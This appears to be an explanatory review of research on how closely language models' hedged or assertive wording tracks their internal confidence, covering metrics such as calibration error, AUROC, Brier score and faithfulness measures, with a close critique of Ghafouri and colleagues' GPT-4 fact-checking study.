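# The mismatch between how certain language models sound and how confident they are

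## What is the difference between sounding sure, being sure and being right?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent prose that can sound more or less certain. "Obama was born in 1961" sounds firmer than "I think Obama was born in 1961", and readers use such differences to decide how far to trust an answer and whether to check it. This can mislead them, because a model's wording may be firmer or more tentative than its own confidence warrants, and most users see only the wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) formally defines this mismatch. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) measures it in GPT-4's fact-checks of political claims.

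### Three quantities and one question

Assertiveness is how certain a text sounds to a reader, regardless of the model's confidence. It is lowered by hedges, also known as epistemic markers, which are words or phrases that signal doubt, such as "probably" or "I think". Yona and colleagues call assertiveness "decisiveness" and quantify it as the probability a reader would give to a claim after seeing only the response. Internal confidence is how sure the model is of its answer, which need not imply anything like a feeling. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they estimate it using a proxy. Accuracy is whether the answer is right.

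Take the question "When was Barack Obama born?" and suppose that someone puts it to several models, then asks each of them the same thing another 20 times. The share of repeated answers that do not contradict the first gives an estimate of internal confidence, known as sampling consistency. With made-up figures, and 1961 as the correct year, the results might look like this:

| Answer | Repeats that agree | Internal confidence | Assertiveness | Right? | Faithful? |
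|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1961." | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure." | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Yes | No, too timid |
| "He was born in 1961." | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes | No, too firm |
| "He was born in 1962." | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| "I think it was 1962, but I'm not sure." | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | Yes |

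Faithfulness is agreement between an answer's assertiveness and the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. If the correct year is 1961, a model that is equally likely to give either of two years and writes "1961" without hedging is right by luck but unfaithful, because its wording hides from the reader that it was as likely to give the other year. A model that gives 1962 almost every time, and writes it without hedging, is faithful but wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such cases "honest mistakes". Only more knowledge can correct them, because the wording already matches the model's confidence.

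Calibration concerns the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence are right. Unlike faithfulness, calibration is defined only over many answers. The remaining gap, between assertiveness and accuracy, hurts users most directly. It can arise because the model is overconfident or because its prose overstates a reasonable level of confidence.

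The literature does not always distinguish between sounding sure, being sure and being right. Ghafouri and colleagues introduce their goal, epistemic calibration, as a match between the model's language and its internal confidence, but they formally define it as a match with "actual reliability or correctness". The confident "1962" is calibrated under one of these descriptions and miscalibrated under the other.

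### Calibrated and still uninformative

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to check. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score. The scores lack discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

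Three measures recur in this research, and the example shows how they differ. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by their size. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

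Suppose the constant model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. Its calibration error is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model also gets 60 of 100 right, but it gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right. Its calibration error is also 0, but its AUROC is 0.875 and its Brier score is 0.105. The second model's confidence is more useful for deciding which answers to double-check, a difference that calibration error alone does not show.

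When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, avoiding errors means withholding many right answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, a typical figure for factual questions. To bring its errors down to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

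### Stand-ins for internal confidence

The most direct estimate of a model's confidence comes from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next one. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is a natural measure of confidence. In free text, the probability reflects both confidence in a claim and preference for a phrasing. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, pointed out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model is sure of the claim. Token probabilities can also overstate confidence. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, cite the false sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows easily from the last. Michael,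 BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that written reasoning also distorts the estimate, because naming option C in the reasoning biases the probability of C as the final answer. Many commercial systems do not reveal token probabilities at all.

Sampling consistency avoids the problem of phrasing because it counts "1961" and "August 4, 1961" as agreement. Semantic entropy, a related method, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. Both methods require running the model many times, and their results depend on how many answers the researcher samples and how much randomness the settings allow.

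A third approach trains a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activations. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. The probes worked, but in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, a crude classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe was informative. The probe may have detected which questions look hard.

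The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbalized confidence is confidence expressed in a model's output, usually as a number such as "80%". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that this number may reflect a learned style of communication. Ghosh and colleagues found some evidence for this. They prompted five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. The formats barely correlated with one another (0.13, −0.07 and 0.25). Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in about 27% of those cases the same model passed when a wrong answer carried a penalty.

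Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence scores with token probabilities in 30 openly available models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, which suggests that the two methods don't track the same underlying quantity. They treat token probabilities as a proxy for a model's internal confidence, not as a direct measure of it. The same caution should apply across the field, because any study that finds a gap between prose and internal confidence has compared the prose with one particular proxy.

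### From hedging chatbots to stated percentages

The first research on the subject studied wording. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot trivia questions, of which it got about 5% right. Human annotators labelled each reply for correctness and for confidence of tone. Of the replies that sounded confident, 13.7% were correct. The researchers then trained a predictor of correctness on the chatbot's internal states and used its output to steer the tone of each reply, which raised the figure to 38.9%. The figure rose because the chatbot sounded confident less often, in 72 of 3,793 replies instead of 1,062. The study compared tone only with correctness, so it shows whether the chatbot's tone matched the facts but not whether it matched the chatbot's confidence.

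Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction problems to state its confidence as a number after each answer. The training target was the model's actual success rate on that type of problem. The skill carried over in part to unfamiliar arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence was clearly more accurate than token probabilities (a squared error of 22.0 against 37.4, in percentage terms), but on multiplication and division it was less accurate (15.5 against 10.4).

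By 2023, widely used models had gone through post-training, which follows the initial learning from text and turns a model into an assistant, partly by training it on human preferences. Several studies suggested that this stage makes a model's probabilities less well calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that asking a model to state its confidence as a number recovered some of the lost calibration. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 using probabilities estimated from repeated answers and 0.068 using a stated probability. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the error was still 0.389. Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results from five models, including GPT-4. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and this was well above their accuracy.

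All of this work judged a model's confidence by whether its answers were right. In 2024, Yona and colleagues and Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared how certain an answer sounded with the model's internal confidence in it.

### Stated confidence in 2026

The confidence that models state has become more accurate, but unevenly. In a preregistered study, with the main analyses fixed in advance, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were more overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also seen in people and known as the hard-easy effect.

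The researchers built a test called LifeEval to isolate the effect of difficulty. It gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, since any noisy confidence signal that responds too little to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Models sold as reasoning models did far better than ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

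ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some call for spatial reasoning or exact calculation, some for the recall of a specific word in a well-known book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day. Random guessing with an honest 25% earns a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, did far worse.

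The comparison with the volunteer makes the models look somewhat better than they are. One person is a weak baseline, and the Brier score depends on knowledge as well as the ability to judge it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence on every question, they would have scored about 0.143 and 0.208. Compared with those scores, the volunteer's actual confidence judgments cut the score by half, and Gemini's cut it by a little over a quarter.

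Models' stated confidence is much less accurate on problems at the edge of what they can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, then gave a probability of success for each. Eight turned out to be solved already and five had defective statements. For the other 87, its mean forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved only nine, with proofs formalized in the Lean proof language. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% for every conjecture.

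Yet the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above, and five of the remaining 70. Its forecasts are badly wrong as probabilities but still useful for choosing where to direct effort, which is the reverse of the model that assigns 60% to everything. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because selecting only problems with high forecasts favours those the model overrates. A forecast of future success also differs from confidence in an answer already given.

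Not all models are overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is a narrow case study in which six models tried to match three short texts to the ages and genders of their writers. Claude Fable 5 stated 67% confidence on average and was right 94% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 stated 88% and was right 23% of the time.

### Why good numbers do not vouch for the prose

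People who ask a chatbot when Obama was born usually don't ask how confident it is, so they get a sentence without a percentage. A model could report 60% confidence whenever a researcher asks, be right 60% of the time, and still write "Obama was born in 1961" without a hedge when nobody asks for a percentage. A Brier score computed from the percentages would not detect this mismatch. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

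It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Lin and colleagues observed that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs. ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that their figures may partly reflect the framing of the prompt. A model might learn that it gets 60% of questions about obscure birthdays right and state 60% confidence on all of them, even though, when asked repeatedly, it always gives the same answer to some and different answers to others. To find out whether a model's prose matches its internal confidence, a researcher has to score how confident the prose sounds and separately estimate the model's internal confidence in the same answer.

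## How did Ghafouri and colleagues measure the mismatch, and what did they find?

Ghafouri and colleagues studied GPT-4's written explanations of why a political claim is true or false. They trained a second model to score how assertive each explanation sounds, and they estimated GPT-4's internal confidence in the same explanations by prompting it for a number. They posted the paper in November 2024, presented it at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and posted a revised version in June 2025. The assertiveness scorer is a clear advance on earlier tools. The finding of a mismatch rests on a handful of correlations, which are harder to interpret.

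### Scoring how assertive a text sounds

Earlier automatic measures of certainty were too narrow for the several paragraphs of argument that a chatbot may write about a politician's claim. Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens had trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to rate certainty in news and scientific articles. Another approach scored texts by looking for words from a list of epistemic markers.

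Ghafouri and colleagues gathered 800 texts, 160 from each of five sources:

- arguments by people and language models from a persuasion study by the AI company Anthropic
- reader comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*
- successful arguments from the Reddit forum Change My View
- assessments of political claims by Meta's Llama 3 8B model
- the scientific statements that Pei and Jurgens had used

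Three expert coders and 11 others rated the texts from 0 ("not at all assertive") to 10 ("extremely assertive"). The researchers told them to judge how strongly and confidently a text presents its arguments, so "This is certainly the case" would rank above "This might be the case". That definition mixes force with certainty, but an angry newspaper comment can be very forceful without expressing much certainty. The correlation between each coder's ratings and the average rating ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.70.

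The researchers then compared seven scorers by their squared error against the human ratings. The best was a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on the ratings, rounded to one decimal place. On a random split of the data, its error was less than half that of the earlier methods. This test is lenient because the test texts come from the same five sources as the training texts, so the researchers also trained the models on four sources and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each source.

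| Scorer | Mean error on held-out sources | Error on Llama 3's assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens's SciBERT model | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 1.26 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on rounded ratings | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned on rounded ratings | 0.87 | 0.92 |

On this test, fine-tuned GPT-4o's error was 37% lower than SciBERT's. One of the five sources was SciBERT's own training data, which gave SciBERT a slight advantage. Without that source, GPT-4o's error was 44% lower. GPT-4o did worst on Llama 3's assessments of political claims, the texts most like the explanations it would later score. The final scorer's training data included such assessments, so its error on them is probably below 1.42.

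Ghafouri and colleagues added the 11B Llama model in March 2025. It beat fine-tuned GPT-4o on all five sources, and other researchers can download and run it. The team kept GPT-4o as the scorer for the rest of the study because they lacked the resources to switch.

The errors rank the scorers, but they don't establish how good the best one is, because the researchers call them "standardized" without defining the unit. If the unit is the variance of the human ratings, a common convention, then a scorer that always guessed the average rating would have an error of 1. Only the 11B Llama model has an average error below that.

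### Comparing the wording with GPT-4's confidence

The political claims come from LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 short statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated on a six-point scale, from "true" to "pants on fire". Ghafouri and colleagues collapsed the six ratings into true and false, as researchers usually do.

The revised paper takes its confidence measure from *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 receives a claim, writes an analysis of it, and then gives a score between 0, for "definitively false", and 100, for "definitively true". This is a form of verbalized confidence. The researchers next apply Platt's method, which fits a logistic curve to the scores:

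p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here, s is GPT-4's score, and p is the estimated probability that the claim is true. The researchers choose the constants a and b so that p fits PolitiFact's verdicts on a separate set of claims. Pelrine and colleagues got a calibration error of 5.9% this way.

Rescaling makes the score a better estimate of the chance that a claim is true, but a less faithful record of how sure GPT-4 said it was. For example, if GPT-4 gives a score of 95 to many claims and 75% of them are true, Platt's method turns 95 into roughly 0.75. Rescaling doesn't affect a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of scores, because the rising curve used in Platt's method keeps the scores in the same order.

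The Spearman correlation between the confidence and assertiveness scores was 0.3, where 1 would mean the two scores gave the same ranking and 0 would mean no relationship. The confidence scores varied widely, while the assertiveness scores clustered toward the middle of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that wording and confidence were significantly misaligned. In their abstract, they describe this as a gap between wording and "actual accuracy", but the correlation does not measure accuracy.

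### What readers heard

To check that the scorer matches human perception, the researchers surveyed 467 people from a cross-section of the US population. Each person read four claims with GPT's verdict and explanation and rated how assertive each explanation sounded, which gave 1,868 ratings. They excluded people who failed attention checks. One check was an instruction hidden in an explanation, which told people to choose 6 and language models to choose 1.

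Each explanation existed in three versions. GPT-4 wrote the original. GPT-4o then rewrote it twice, once in the uncertain language of someone discussing an unfamiliar topic and once in the style of a confident chief executive addressing the company. The Spearman correlations were:

| Measures | All versions | Less assertive | Unaltered | More assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer and human ratings | 0.593 | 0.048 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
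| Confidence and scorer | 0.054 | −0.017 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Confidence and human ratings | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.194 | 0.219 |

In the body of the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their order. The correlation is 0.55 between the scorer's ratings and human ratings, and 0.064 between GPT-4's confidence and the scorer's ratings. The contrast looks stark with either kind of correlation. The scorer's ratings broadly match readers' judgments of which texts sound assertive, but GPT-4's confidence is almost unrelated to those ratings.

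The 0.593 correlation overstates how well the scorer does on the explanations users actually see, though. Rewriting the explanations widened the range of assertiveness, and most scorers could tell the chief executive's version from the hesitant amateur's. Among the unaltered explanations, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.400.

Some of the scorer's errors look large. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that Donald Trump "did indeed suggest" negotiating down the national debt, and ended by referring to "the fact" that he had. The scorer gave this explanation an assertiveness of 0.0, the lowest possible score. The researchers list a temperature of 1.5 among the scorer's settings, a high level of randomness that could contribute to such errors.

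Random errors of this kind weaken any correlation with confidence. Suppose the scorer's results correlate at 0.5 with how assertive readers find the unaltered explanations. Even if GPT-4's wording followed its confidence perfectly, the scorer's results would then correlate with confidence at only 0.5, so an observed 0.3 would be much weaker evidence of a mismatch. But scorer noise can't fully explain the low correlation, because the human ratings don't depend on the scorer and their correlation with confidence was also low for the unaltered explanations, at 0.194.

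### Sure that a claim is false

A more serious doubt is about the confidence score, and it affects every correlation with confidence in the study. Pelrine and colleagues designed their score to measure how likely a claim is to be true. A model should give a score near 0 if it is certain the claim is false, and about 50 if it has no idea. Confidence in the verdict is therefore high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle. A researcher can calculate it from the probability of truth, p, as |2p − 1|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1.

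A made-up example shows how much depends on this step:

| Probability of truth, p | GPT-4's view of the claim | Assertiveness | Confidence, \|2p − 1\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost surely false | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | Probably false | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | No idea | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | Probably true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | Almost surely true | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The wording in these five cases follows confidence exactly, with a correlation of 1 between the last two columns. The correlation between assertiveness and p is zero, because assertiveness falls over the first half of the scale and rises by the same amount over the second. A researcher who skipped the conversion would therefore report a complete mismatch where there was none. LIAR contains roughly as many false claims as true ones, so the error would affect a large share of the data. Without the conversion, the reported 0.3 would mean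 only that GPT-4 writes somewhat more firmly about claims it considers true.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't state whether they converted the scores, but several details suggest that they did not. In the caption to their calibration diagram, they equate the model's certainty with "the predicted probability of an example being true". In an appendix, they treat scores of about 50 out of 100 as the most uncertain. They also report a certainty of 0.04 for an emphatic passage about environmental policy, which calls any politician who disagrees "fundamentally misinformed or deliberately misleading". That score makes much more sense if GPT-4 was almost sure that the claim was false than if it had no idea whether the claim was true.

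Other details, however, suggest that the scores were converted. A claim that insured Floridians pay about $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured has a certainty of 0.03. GPT-4 wrote that the exact amount was challenging to quantify and listed several reasons. That explanation fits low confidence much better than near-certainty that the claim is false. Pelrine and colleagues also found that few probabilities of truth were close to 0 or 1 after Platt rescaling, so an unconverted 0.03 would be unusual. A converted 0.03 corresponds to a p of about 0.485 or 0.515.

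The team knew about the problem. The 2024 version of the paper takes its confidence measure from *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (Rivera, Godbout and colleagues, 2024), and the two papers share three authors. Rivera and colleagues asked GPT-4 for several truth scores per claim and averaged their distance from 50, for the reason given above. This measure had the lowest calibration error of the six consistency measures they compared. They also tried prompts that asked GPT-4 directly how certain it was of its answer, which would make conversion unnecessary.

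The code in the repository that the paper names should show what the researchers did. If they converted the scores, the order of the steps also matters. Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned toward "true". When the prompt asked for no explanation, they got the best results on their validation data by separating true from false at 71 instead of 50. A raw score of 60 is on the "true" side of 50, but after rescaling it could correspond to a claim that is more likely false.

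### Explanations rewritten to order

The survey's correlation between confidence and predicted assertiveness was only 0.054, partly because of how the survey was designed. Each claim had one confidence score but three explanations, two of which GPT-4o had been instructed to make sound more or less assertive. Those changes didn't depend on GPT-4's confidence, so they could only weaken the correlation.

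If the confidence scores are the same for all three versions and the correlation within each version is r, the pooled Pearson correlation is r multiplied by the square root of the share of variance in assertiveness that lies within versions. For example, if rewriting accounts for three quarters of the variance, one quarter lies within versions. The square root of one quarter is one half, so a correlation of 0.30 within each version becomes 0.15 in the pooled data.

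The fair test uses only the unaltered explanations, for which the correlation was 0.140 (p = 0.21). Judging from the p-value, the survey covered only about 80 of these, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.08 to 0.35, which includes both zero and the earlier 0.3. The larger LIAR comparison is therefore better evidence of how closely GPT-4's wording follows its confidence, provided that the confidence score does measure confidence.

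### Too firm, or just too uniform?

Even a reliable correlation would show only whether assertiveness and confidence rise and fall together. If a model always sounded 30 points more certain than it was, the correlation would be perfect even though every answer was misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a model could do well on their measure and still be "excessively bombastic or timid" on average, and they leave that problem to later work.

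Elsewhere in the paper, however, they compare the levels of assertiveness and confidence, reporting that GPT-4's explanations are "significantly over-assertive" when its confidence is low. Uniform wording would produce this pattern even if GPT-4 had no general tendency to overstate its confidence. If every explanation scored 0.6 for assertiveness, those with a confidence of 0.2 would look much too firm, and those with a confidence of 0.9 would look too timid. The actual assertiveness scores clustered toward the middle while confidence varied widely, so we should expect some explanations of each kind.

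The two scales are not directly comparable. A rating of 6 out of 10 for assertiveness doesn't mean that a reader would think the claim has a 60% chance of being true. Before subtracting one score from the other, a researcher needs to know what probability readers infer from a given wording, which is how Yona and colleagues define decisiveness.

Assertive wording can also convey doubt. If GPT-4 writes that the evidence is plainly insufficient to judge a claim, it sounds firm while reporting low confidence, and no reader is misled. It has many occasions to write this about LIAR, which includes fragments such as "On banning earmarks" and statements by unnamed speakers. When Pelrine and colleagues let GPT-4 answer 0.5 for claims that it was unsure about or that lacked context, it did so for 914 of the 1,267 claims in the test set. It classified 82.2% of the rest correctly, compared with 68.4%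 of the whole set when prompted for an analysis and then a score.

Ghafouri and colleagues recognize this problem too and suggest adding a third verdict, "unverified". They also write that when they controlled for strong assertions of uncertainty, the model "remains heavily skewed towards over-assertiveness". The appendix they cite for this reports 86.7% agreement in labelling the explanations, or a kappa of 0.75 after correcting for chance, but it has no figures to support the claim, such as how often or by how much the wording was too strong.

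Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't test whether the wording changes what people believe. They asked respondents to rate how assertive an explanation sounded, but not whether it had persuaded them or whether they would have checked it. They list this as a limitation. Their abstract warns that overstated certainty "may mislead users on a massive scale", and that warning needs support from research on how users respond to confident answers.

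## Does the mismatch appear under other measures and in newer models?

Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 between GPT-4's wording and its confidence, but their confidence score may not have measured confidence. A measure that Yona and colleagues proposed earlier in 2024 avoids this problem by using the model's confidence in its own claim rather than the probability that someone else's claim is true. Later studies have applied versions of this measure to newer models and to reasoning models. They also find that wording reflects confidence poorly, but they disagree about how poorly and about whether models sound too sure or not sure enough.

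### Subtracting confidence from wording

For an answer that makes n claims, the measure is:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |assertiveness − confidence|

The sum runs over the claims, and both quantities go from 0 to 1. Hedging too much lowers faithfulness as much as hedging too little. Suppose a model writes that Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." If its confidence is 100% in the first claim and 95% in the second, but a reader would give the second only a 50% chance, the gaps are 0 and 0.45. The average gap is 0.225, so the answer's faithfulness is 1 − 0.225, or 0.775.

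Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to score assertiveness and to measure sampling consistency from 20 repeated answers per question. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

A plain average of these faithfulness scores would overstate how faithful confident models are. If a model always sounds certain, its faithfulness on each question equals its confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8 even if it never adjusted its wording. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten bands of confidence, average the scores within each band, and give every band equal weight to get a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, and its average across all ten is 0.5.

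The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three sizes of Gemini on real search queries and on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, many of them obscure. With a plain prompt, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. None of the models hedged any answers, although even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 in confidence on PopQA.

Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped some of them. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but only 0.59 on the search queries. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.53 to 0.58 on PopQA, and to 0.63 when the prompt included examples of good hedging. With similar examples, Gemini Ultra fell back to 0.53.

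Even 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. The table shows what some simple policies would score if a model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Wording | Does it follow confidence? | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Always fully certain | No | 0.50 |
| Random, with every level equally likely | No | 0.67 |
| Always "probably", if readers take it to mean 70% | No | 0.71 |
| Always half sure | No | 0.75 |
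| 30 points surer than the model, up to 100% | Yes | 0.75 |
| Exactly as sure as the model | Yes | 1.00 |

A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would have scored higher than every result in the study. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for random wording too, but that holds only if the wording flips between total certainty and total doubt. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges carry any information about its confidence. Yona and colleagues also plot assertiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt. These plots are better evidence, and they show only a weak correlation.

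Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it misses a constant exaggeration. A convincing test of faithfulness needs both measures.

### Could hedges have a private meaning?

Both measures assume that a model's hedges should mean what they mean to people. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. This would mislead a new reader, though anyone who knew the pattern could recover the model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use hedges this consistently.

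They define a hedge's marker internal confidence as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge, within one set of questions. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to hedge when uncertain, with no more than one hedge per sentence. They estimated confidence from 20 repeated answers, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker in its own right. Here are some of the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

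| Hedge | PopQA (often obscure facts) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Qwen3-32B is more confident when it writes "possibly" about a science question than when it writes "probably" about an obscure film director. A reader who learned how much confidence these words signal on one subject would therefore misjudge the model's confidence on another.

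To measure this effect, Liu and Cohan used each hedge's average on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing the same hedge. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from a different one. All 13 models had a larger error on a different dataset, though Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.11 to 0.13.

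A small error can also mean that a model's average confidence is about the same whichever hedge it uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 within datasets and 0.12 across them. But its average confidence varied little from hedge to hedge within a dataset, with a standard deviation of only about 8% of the mean, so a single number would have predicted its confidence almost as well as the hedges did.

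Differences in difficulty could explain much of the shift between datasets. If a model used hedges at random, the average confidence behind each hedge would equal the model's average confidence on that dataset, which would be high for easy questions and low for hard ones. The data partly support this explanation. Across datasets, the average confidence behind a hedge from GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.63 with the model's accuracy.

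Hedges could still be useful if they kept the same order from one subject to the next, with "probably" always above "possibly". Most of the apparent consistency in their order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the rank correlation between datasets fell in 11 of the 13 models. It fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

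The choice of hedge still carries some information. Among six common hedges that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B, "might" and "possibly" had the two lowest average confidence estimates in 10 of the 11 datasets. A regular user could learn that "possibly" is weaker than "probably", but not what level of confidence either word stands for. The wording of a single sentence can also be far from the model's estimated confidence. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", yet its estimated confidence in that sentence was 1.00.

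### Scoring a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. Their confidence can rise and fall along the way, and two traces for the same question may share few steps, which makes repeated answers hard to compare. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore scored each step separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how assertive the step sounded, and three methods estimated the model's internal confidence in it:

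- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) takes the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, uses its internal activations to select those linked to the previous step, and carries over part of the confidence from earlier steps.
- DeepConf measures how far the model's likeliest next token stands out from the alternatives.
- Sampling consistency restarts the model ten times from the point just before the step and counts how many of the continuations agree with the original.

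The main comparison covered two open models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a small model trained on the traces of a much larger one, and QwQ-32B is a larger reasoning model from Alibaba. Their average faithfulness scores with a standard prompt were:

| Model | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
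| QwQ-32B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B looks more faithful than QwQ-32B under RCC and DeepConf, but slightly less faithful under sampling consistency. Each model's wording is the same under all three measures, so the reversal comes entirely from how the researchers estimated confidence.

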